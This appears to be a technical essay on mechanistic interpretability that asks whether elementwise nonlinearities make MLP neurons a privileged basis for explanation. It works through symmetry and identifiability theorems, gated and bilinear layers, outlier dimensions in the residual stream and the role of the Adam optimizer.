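# Do privileged bases make MLP neurons the right units for explaining neural networks?

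## What neurons, bases and the residual stream are

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation, roughly as an engineer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers first have to choose which parts of the network to use in the explanation. The oldest candidate is the neuron. Early work on deep networks found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Researchers then noticed neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, and much of the field turned to units that a second network learns from the first one's activity. In autumn 2026 several researchers went back to neurons. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. By the end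 of November the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, was checking one of the supporting measurements on 23 other models.

One argument that neurons are the natural units of explanation is based on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and doesn't require inspecting any particular neuron. Each neuron in a transformer passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes neurons special in a way that other coordinates inside the network are not. Judging this argument requires some technical background.

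### One MLP layer, step by step

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

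Write x for the residual stream at one token. Leaving aside biases and a rescaling step at the entrance, an MLP layer computes

h = σ(W_in x)

and then replaces x by

x + W_out h.

Each row of the matrix W_in holds the input weights of one neuron, and multiplying that row by x measures how far x points in the neuron's input direction. The function σ, an elementwise nonlinearity, then acts on each resulting number separately. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of h are the neurons' activations. Each column of W_out is one neuron's fixed output vector. The layer scales each output vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results, and adds that sum to the stream.

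Here is a made-up example with two stream coordinates and three neurons. Let x = (3, 1), and let the neurons have input weights (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Their dot products with x are 3, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into activations of 3, 0 and 1. The second neuron adds nothing to the stream, whatever its output vector, because its activation is 0. If the first neuron's output vector is (0, 1) and the third's is (1, −1), the layer adds 3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (1, 2), and the stream becomes (4, 3).

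In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" only for a value taken after the nonlinearity, and the argument about special axes depends on that definition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned units used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W_out, as the baseline. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream.

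### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most recent open models use a more complicated neuron, with two sets of input weights:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so each neuron's gate value multiplies only that neuron's up value. SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It stays close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and it dips slightly below zero in between. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve models with gated neurons, including models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The Gemma models in their set use a similar function, GeLU, instead of SiLU.

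Unlike a plain ReLU activation, a gated activation can be strongly negative, because the up value can have either sign. If the gate value is 4 and the up value is 2, the activation is about 7.9; if the up value is −2 instead, it is about −7.9. If the gate value is −4, the activation is only about 0.14 in size either way, so the gate is effectively closed. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. The two can happen in quite different contexts, so researchers often describe each sign separately and call it a pole of the neuron. Which pole ends up positive after training is arbitrary, because, as Gerstner and Schütze note, flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

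*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text calls for the password cracker John the Ripper and when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate opens only for negative activations, so the neuron adds the negative of its output vector. Someone who looked only at the texts with the highest positive activations would miss what this neuron does.

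### Axes, features and superposition

A basis is a set of axes that lets one write a vector as a list of numbers. A rotation turns the axes but preserves lengths and angles. If the first axis turns to run through the point (3, 4), the point's coordinates become (5, 0), and no information is lost. Rotating the axes of the residual stream does not change the model's behaviour, provided that one also adjusts every matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) therefore saw no reason in the architecture to expect single coordinates of the stream to mean anything, but they found that trained models depart from this expectation.

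A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the language of a passage. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, which need not be an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case of an ideal image classifier whose features do lie along axes, with one neuron for the colour red and another for a left-facing curve.

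Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are present at once. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes this explanation from the observation that neurons are polysemantic.

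A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the supposed overlap. It rewrites the activation vector as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the f's say how active each one is. A penalty during training keeps most of the f's at zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to an MLP layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

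### The 2021 definition of a privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues defined a privileged basis in 2021, and later papers repeat their definition. A basis is privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". They classify MLP activations, attention patterns and tokens as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and attention's queries, keys and values as lacking one. They conclude that looking at single coordinates is a sensible way to study MLP activations but makes little sense for the residual stream.

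This definition links a cause in the architecture to an effect on what the network learns, and Arora and colleagues keep both parts when they restate it in 2026. Anyone can check that a layer contains an elementwise nonlinearity before training begins, but finding out whether features line up with the neurons requires studying the trained network. The 2021 paper already gave reason to doubt that they do. It reports that neurons were hard to form hypotheses about, even though the activation function had been expected to help. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

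A weaker sense of the term is therefore more useful. A basis is privileged in this sense if the architecture or training makes its axes behave differently from arbitrary directions. The neuron basis can then be privileged even if no feature lies along any of its axes.

### Why explanations need units

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) stresses how odd it is that researchers know every weight in a network, can compute every intermediate value exactly and can intervene anywhere, yet still do not understand the system. A complete, accurate trace of an eight-billion-parameter model would list about eight billion multiplications for each token. It would not explain why the model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has", because it does not show which multiplications mattered for that choice or what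 would carry over to other sentences.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. A good explanation exploits regularities, so that a short statement lets someone reproduce or predict many observations. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it. Bricken and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the size of the space of possible internal states, which grows exponentially with the model. They see no way to search that space unless it can be broken into components that people can understand one at a time. Describing a circuit, meaning a small set of units and connections that accounts for some behaviour, also requires deciding what the units are.

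That decision also fixes how much detail an explanation can show. With learned features, researchers can choose the level of detail by changing the number of features. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a small set gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large set brings out subtler properties. Researchers can't adjust the number of neurons in this way because the architecture fixes it in advance.

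### Four claims about neurons

Arguments for neurons tend to mix four claims:

1. The network's computation treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.
2. Training places features along those axes.
3. People can describe what single neurons do.
4. Neurons are the right grain for explanation, neither too fine nor too coarse.

It is easy to move from one step in this list to the next without noticing. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, begin a sentence by saying that the nonlinearity breaks rotational symmetry and end it by saying that neurons are more likely to be "independently meaningful" and therefore better suited to interpretability. That may well be true, but each step needs its own support.

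A privileged basis does not guarantee one feature per axis. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, never two at once, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. Superposition cannot be the reason, because there is only one axis.

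Alignment also doesn't guarantee that people can describe the result. A feature might align exactly with a neuron and still correspond to no human concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of well-generalising networks, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A neuron can also be describable without aligning with a single feature. For example, "cat faces or car fronts" clearly describes a neuron that mixes two features. Tigges and colleagues rely on this when they characterise a neuron by the computational roles it plays. They count the neuron as tractable if the roles are few and a short description covers them.

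Parts that can be described may still be the wrong parts for an explanation. A reader can identify every letter in a sentence, but would explain its meaning by the words. Tigges and colleagues point out that the meaningful units might have turned out to be clusters of neurons, or directions and curved surfaces in activation space, rather than individual neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think something like this is generally true, and that researchers have to posit the relevant variables and then discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. What makes one choice of units better than another is partly a philosophical question, which theories of causal explanation can help answer.

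The question is how far the first claim supports the fourth. The proof of the first claim depends on what happens when one rotates a vector before applying an elementwise nonlinearity.

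## Why an elementwise nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes

We can test whether a set of axes is special by swapping it for another set and checking whether the network can still compute the same function in the same form. The swap works for a huge range of new axes in the residual stream, but almost never in the hidden layer of an MLP, because the nonlinearity there acts on each coordinate separately.

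### Changing the axes of the residual stream

Ignore normalisation at first, and choose any invertible matrix M that acts on the stream. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by M: the token embeddings, the attention outputs and each MLP's W_out. The stream then holds Mx wherever it used to hold x. Next, multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by M⁻¹, including each W_in and the final matrix that scores the next token. A read becomes

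(W_in M⁻¹)(Mx) = W_in x,

so every neuron receives the same input as before, and the model's outputs stay the same. The whole network has to share one M, as *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, points out, because all layers add to the same stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the neurons' activations are identical after a change of this sort. Someone who recorded only those activations could not tell that the stream had changed.

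Normalisation restricts the choice of M. Many open models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root-mean-square size before each layer uses it. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes that size by a factor that depends on x, and no fixed matrix later in the network can compensate. Rotations and reflections remain valid choices because they preserve length, and so does scaling the whole stream by one number.

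RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. These gains restrict rotations of the stream only if they are stored separately. In that case, Sweeney shows that the only rotations and reflections left are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, unless some coordinates share the same gains throughout the network. No two coordinates did in five public models that Sweeney checked. Multiplying the gains into the matrices that read the stream next brings back every rotation, whereas ReLU can't be absorbed into the weights in a comparable way.

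### Why ReLU blocks the same trick

Ferrando and colleagues start from a layer with no nonlinearity at all, which computes W_out W_in x. Insert a rotation R after W_in and its inverse before W_out, and the two cancel. With ReLU in between, the layer computes

W_out R⁻¹ ReLU(R W_in x),

and R can no longer reach R⁻¹.

ReLU can give different results for the same input depending only on the axes along which it clips. If two neurons have inputs z = (1, −1), ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees anticlockwise, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back returns (1, −1). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees clockwise instead, we get (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

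No other matrix works in place of R⁻¹ either, as the input (−1, −3) shows. ReLU sends it to (0, 0). The anticlockwise rotation turns (−1, −3) into (√2, −2√2), which ReLU sends to (√2, 0). No matrix can turn (0, 0) into (√2, 0), because every matrix sends (0, 0) to itself.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turn this into a general condition. One can apply an invertible matrix A before the nonlinearity and cancel it afterwards only if there is a matrix B such that

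σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

They call the set of matrices A that meet this condition the intertwiner group of σ, and their proof of what it contains is short. Differentiate the i-th coordinate of both sides with respect to z_j:

σ′((Az)_i) a_ij = b_ij σ′(z_j).

Suppose that row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If we hold z_j at a value where σ has a nonzero slope and vary z_k, the right-hand side stays constant while (Az)_i, on the left, takes every real value. The slope of σ would then have to be the same everywhere, so σ would be a straight line. Each row of A therefore has just one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries fall in different columns, so A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each of them by a number. The proof requires only that σ is not constant or a straight line and that it has a slope at all but finitely many points.

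The argument depends on σ acting on each coordinate separately, and nonlinearity alone is not enough. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes radial functions, which are nonlinear but multiply the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotating before or after the function gives the same result. A network with radial nonlinearities would therefore have no privileged neuron axes.

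Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for ReLU. If every matrix in ReLU's group maps a finite set of half-lines from the origin onto itself, then those half-lines all lie along the neuron axes. The neuron axes are therefore the only directions that the symmetries single out in this way.

In a simple test of the theory, the same researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. They transformed the inputs to one layer of ReLUs, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell significantly less when they randomly reordered the inputs and rescaled them by positive factors than when they applied a random rotation. We would expect this if later layers can undo reordering and positive rescaling but not rotation.

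### How much freedom remains

Whether a neuron can be rescaled without changing the layer's output depends on σ. ReLU(λz) equals λReLU(z) for any positive λ, so doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output vector leaves the output unchanged. A SiLU neuron can't be rescaled this way, because if SiLU(λz) = μSiLU(z) for all z, then comparing slopes at zero gives μ = λ, and the definition of SiLU then gives λ = 1. Sweeney notes that plain GELU and SiLU layers don't allow sign flips either.

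Gated layers are more flexible because the up value enters as a plain multiplication. You can multiply a neuron's up weights by any nonzero number, positive or negative, and divide its output vector by the same number without changing the layer's output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate weights can't be rescaled this way, since they feed into SiLU.

| Hidden layer | Changes that cancel out |
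|---|---|
| No nonlinearity | Any invertible matrix |
| Radial nonlinearity | Any rotation or reflection |
| ReLU | Reordering neurons; rescaling a neuron by a positive number |
| Tanh | Reordering neurons; flipping a neuron's sign |
| GELU or SiLU, ungated | Reordering neurons |
| GELU or SiLU, gated | Reordering neurons; rescaling a neuron's up weights by any nonzero number |

A neuron's index therefore means nothing outside its own model. Gerstner and Schütze noted that the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, and the table shows that the size of its activation is arbitrary too. In the earlier example of a gated neuron with an activation of about 7.9, multiplying the up weights by −10 and dividing the output vector by −10 changes the activation to about −79, but the neuron still adds exactly the same vector to the stream. This makes it risky to rank different neurons by raw activation.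 The product of activation and output vector is safe to use because none of the changes listed for elementwise and gated layers affects it.

### When behaviour alone determines the neurons

Identifiability theorems extend the comparison beyond relabelled copies of a network. Under certain conditions, they show that no quite different set of neurons, with activations that no matrix could turn into the originals, computes the same function. If such a set existed, the original neurons would only reflect how the function happened to be implemented.

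Sussmann proved such a theorem in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states it for functions of the form

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

The theorem requires that no neuron be redundant. No aᵢ may be zero, since that neuron would have no effect, and no bᵢ may be zero, since that neuron would be constant. No two neurons may have the same pair (b, c), or exactly opposite pairs, because they could be merged. If two neurons have the same pair, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so weights of 1 and 2 give the same function as weights of 5 and −2. When these conditions hold, any two networks that compute the same function have the same neurons, up to reordering and sign flips.

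Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended this to tanh networks of any depth. Their proof allows the network's input to take complex values, where tanh goes to infinity at evenly spaced points. Each first-layer neuron produces its own row of these points, and the points from each later layer cluster around those of the layer before. Someone with complete knowledge of the function could therefore work out the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the weights, again up to order and sign. The proof requires that all weights are nonzero, that biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Typical weights meet these conditions.

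The kinks in a ReLU network's function are evidence that the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes. The function is piecewise linear, and its pieces meet where some neuron's input crosses zero. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) uses these boundaries to recover the weights layer by layer. It gives conditions under which the function, even on only part of the input space, determines a deep network up to reordering and positive rescaling of its neurons. Some condition is necessary because a neuron that never switches on creates no kink and could have almost any weights.

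*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the broadest result for ReLU networks. Every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weight settings. These settings are not rare coincidences, because any small enough change to one of them gives another setting in the set. But "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not show that most weight settings of a given architecture are identifiable. The paper also constructs open sets of networks in which no neuron is superfluous, yet a continuous family of other weights computes the same function.

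Where these theorems apply, they make the neurons much harder to dismiss as an arbitrary way of dividing up the network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues similarly argue that interpreting a hidden layer is more meaningful if the network's function essentially determines its weights. It is less clear how much this supports treating neurons as the right units in language models, because the theorems cover plain feedforward networks, not transformers with attention, normalisation and gated neurons. Godfrey and colleagues had to modify their account of weight symmetries to allow for even a simple residual connection.

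The theorems also apply only when two networks compute exactly the same function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the outputs of a sequence of networks can shrink towards zero even though any weights that produce those outputs must grow without limit. So two networks can behave almost identically and have very different weights. In practice, separate training runs produce different functions anyway. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than 10% accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. When the connecting layer could be any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), the network lost almost no accuracy. The two networks' neurons therefore corresponded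 fairly well, but not one to one.

Uniqueness is also relative to the type of network. The absolute value function |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so a ReLU network needs two units to compute it, while a network of absolute-value neurons needs only one. If a function is described as a ReLU network, its inputs and outputs can determine the neurons, but they can't show that a ReLU network was the best description to choose.

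### Bilinear layers as a test case

What happens if one keeps the neurons but removes the elementwise nonlinearity? Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a gated layer without the SiLU:

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Each neuron computes two dot products with x and multiplies them. In language modelling, these layers perform better than ordinary ReLU layers and nearly as well as SwiGLU, the gated SiLU layer used in current models.

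The neuron axes still look special by the relabelling test. Mixing the coordinates of Wx and of Vx before multiplying generally gives products of one neuron's first value with another neuron's second value. The original h contains no such products, so in general no matrix applied to h can supply them. Reordering and rescaling the coordinates are the only changes that a matrix applied to h can reproduce for every choice of weights.

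Identifiability, however, can fail badly. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one computing x₁ · x₁ and the other x₂ · x₂, and outputs their sum. Since

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

a layer whose two neurons read the diagonal directions computes exactly the same function. So does a layer at any angle in between. Neither neuron is superfluous, because a single neuron multiplies two dot products and must give zero along some line, while x₁² + x₂² is zero only at the origin. With ReLU there would be no such ambiguity. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has kinks where x₁ = 0 and where x₂ = 0, and rotated neurons would put the kinks somewhere else.

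Pearce and colleagues make use of this freedom. Pick a direction u in the layer's output, and the amount of output along u is xᵀQx, where the matrix Q combines the contributions of all neurons. The neurons themselves have dropped out of the formula. One can take Q to be symmetric and rewrite the output as

λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where the v's are perpendicular input directions, the eigenvectors of Q, and the λ's are their eigenvalues. This is an exact rewriting of what the layer does along u, and it replaces the neurons with directions that do not interact.

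For a classifier of handwritten digits, the natural choice of u is the output direction for each digit. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were of noticeable size. The two leading positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke of the 5 in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Across training runs, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

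The eigenvectors do not provide one privileged basis for the whole layer, because each output direction u has its own set. They are also not unique when eigenvalues are equal, as in x₁² + x₂². Finding them requires choosing u first. In digit classification, the digits are obvious choices, but for language models Pearce and colleagues also used features from sparse autoencoders. A bilinear layer's implementation treats its neurons separately, but its function may not determine them, although it might in a particular layer with many outputs. According to the literature that Grillo and Montúfar review, polynomial activations of sufficiently high degree make networks identifiable, but squares and products are too low in degree to guarantee this.

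A layer without any elementwise nonlinearity can perform nearly as well as a standard MLP layer, and the readable structure in its weights may be in directions other than the neurons. This weakens the argument that privileged axes make neurons good units of explanation.

### Special axes without features

The symmetry argument depends only on the form of the layer, not on data, training or learned weights, so it also applies to an untrained network with random weights. The neuron axes of that network are already privileged, in the sense that rotating them changes the function, even though the network has not yet learned any features that could lie along them.

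Godfrey and colleagues only speculate that their theorem might justify the usual focus on single neurons, and they test experimentally whether interpretability depends on the activation function. A symmetry can explain why features might align with the neuron axes if training favors particular directions, but it can't explain why training would favor any.

The neuron axes are special only in how the layer computes h. After ReLU, rotating h doesn't change the output if the inverse rotation is applied to the next matrix, W_out, because W_out is an ordinary matrix that applies no special operation to any direction in activation space. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this in a small network, where the output stays the same to within about 10⁻¹⁴.

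Later layers receive h only through the sum of output vectors added to the stream. If three neurons have output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then activations of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both add (1, 1), and later layers can't distinguish them. In a real model, with four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, W_out maps at least three quarters of the dimensions of activation space to zero, so it matters whether a comparison with learned features uses the MLP's activations or its outputs. This loss of information doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, which assume an observer who can compare outputs across many inputs, whereas a later layer receives only the current sum.

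*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) suggests that a stream coordinate may still respond to the same things as a few neurons if those neurons supply most of what it receives. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the special coordinates in trained models. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) follows earlier work in attributing those coordinates to the optimiser Adam.

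## How the optimizer gives the residual stream preferred axes

In most trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, have values many times larger than the others. By the symmetry argument, no coordinate should stand out in this way. Research into the cause of outlier dimensions has produced the best evidence that training can privilege axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary.

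### Outlier dimensions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found outlier dimensions in BERT and related models, which learn by filling in missing words. These models normalise the stream with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a separate learned gain and bias to each coordinate. In two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, numbers 308 and 381, both the gain and the bias were unusually far from the average in at least half of the layers.

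The models depend heavily on these coordinates. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, setting the gain and bias of one outlier dimension to zero in all 12 layers changed only 24 numbers but raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Doing the same to both outlier dimensions raised it to 7.85, while doing it to a random pair of other dimensions left it at about 2.00.

The outliers' positions seem arbitrary, though. Two public copies of BERT-base, from different repositories, have them in different places and with different signs. The model can also learn to do without them. Scores fell by as much as 44 points when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions in BERT-base after training it on a specific task, but by no more than 3 when they disabled them before that training. Puccetti and colleagues later linked outlier dimensions in such models to how often each token occurs in the training data, so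 these coordinates may carry some information without matching a distinct concept.

BERT is not a clean test of the symmetry argument, because LayerNorm is the last step of each BERT layer and its gains act directly on the vector that the next layer receives. In GPT-2 the last step is multiplication by an ordinary matrix, and Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect there. Tim Dettmers then reported that large transformers have coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this is hard to reconcile with an arbitrary choice of axes. A feature in an arbitrary direction should be spread over all d coordinates, with each receiving about 1/√d of its size, which is less than 3% when d is 1,280.

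Their own model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream dimensions. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted any value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 dimensions.

### The kurtosis test

The threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't need one. They treated the 1,280 values for a single token as a sample and computed its kurtosis,

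average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²,

where μ is the sample's mean. They then averaged the result over many tokens. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values.

Without a privileged basis, we would expect features to point in random directions. One way to pick a random direction is to draw 1,280 independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution and rescale the list to length one. Each feature then adds Gaussian numbers, multiplied by its strength, to the residual stream. Sums of independent Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian, so the coordinates of the resulting vector should have a kurtosis of about 3.

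Now suppose that 1,279 coordinates hold Gaussian values with variance 1 and the last one holds 20. The average square is about (1,279 + 400)/1,280 ≈ 1.312, and the average fourth power is about (3 × 1,279 + 160,000)/1,280 ≈ 128. The kurtosis is therefore about 128/1.312² ≈ 74. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates, with a typical share of 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, where the kurtosis was far above 3 in the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

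A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 is not evidence against one. If every feature lay exactly along an axis and its strength followed a Gaussian distribution, the coordinates would also look Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely because they expected many features to be absent most of the time.

We also learn little about most of the axes from a high kurtosis. In the example, we could rotate the 1,279 ordinary coordinates among themselves in any way, and the kurtosis would still be about 74. Heavy tails can show that some axes are special, but not that all 1,280 are or that any of them is a good unit of explanation.

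### Narrowing down the cause

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since it subtracts the average and applies a separate gain to each coordinate, and both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not subtract the average and uses one gain for all coordinates. The model performed as well as before, and the tails of its activations were as heavy or slightly heavier. Outliers can therefore arise even when LayerNorm does not depend on the axes.

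Rounding was another possible cause, because computers store numbers with limited precision and lose digits when they add a small number to a very large one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted the weight matrices to match. The loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random starting weights. Rounding in the forward pass therefore does not make the original axes noticeably better than others.

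It could still matter during training, when the computer also rounds gradients. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and the inverse when it wrote back. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Neither design limits the functions a transformer can compute. Both models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

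In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers were still present along the axes of the weight matrices, though not along those in which the stream carries information between layers. Elhage and colleagues also measured the vectors after rotation, just before the MLP layers, and found tails about as heavy as in the original model. In the model with independent rotations, they found only slightly heavy tails there, mainly in the early layers. A single layer apparently creates only a weak preference for its own axes, and large outliers appear when all the layers share the same axes.

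The researchers considered this strong evidence against rounding as the cause. That left Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes of the weight matrices. They called this answer provisional because they had reached it by elimination, and a mechanism they had not thought of might also contribute.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

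An optimiser uses the gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each weight, to decide how to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the step −ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient, and takes the step

−η m / (√v + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, m equals g and v equals g². Each weight then moves by almost exactly η, regardless of its gradient's size.

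Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Leaving out the minus sign, Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (√2, 2√2), and Adam's first step is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (√2, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. With SGD, the step after rotating back would still be proportional to (3, 1), because scaling and rotating a vector give the same result in either order.

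The same thing happens in the stream. Let h be the neurons' activations for one token, and let g now be the gradient with respect to what the MLP layer adds to the stream. The gradient for the entry of W_out that links neuron j to stream coordinate i is gᵢhⱼ. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each entry, so it changes the layer's output for this token by

−η sign(g) × (|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

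The update rule moves every stream coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so it would produce a different change if the stream were rotated first.

This calculation shows that Adam depends on the axes, but not why a few coordinates grow so large. Equal steps might even seem likely to prevent that. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) noticed that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier dimensions, and inferred that Adam gives these weights unusually large updates. Nobody has yet derived this from Adam's update rule.

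He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, supply part of an explanation. Take the stream vectors of n tokens as the rows of a matrix X with d columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Their version of kurtosis, K, first computes the average square of each column and then averages the squares of those d results. It equals 1 if all the coordinates are equally large on average, and d if a single coordinate contains everything. They show that

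n²d K + S = T,

where S is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX, which measure correlations between coordinates, and T is the sum of all the squared entries of XXᵀ, which measure how similar the tokens' vectors are.

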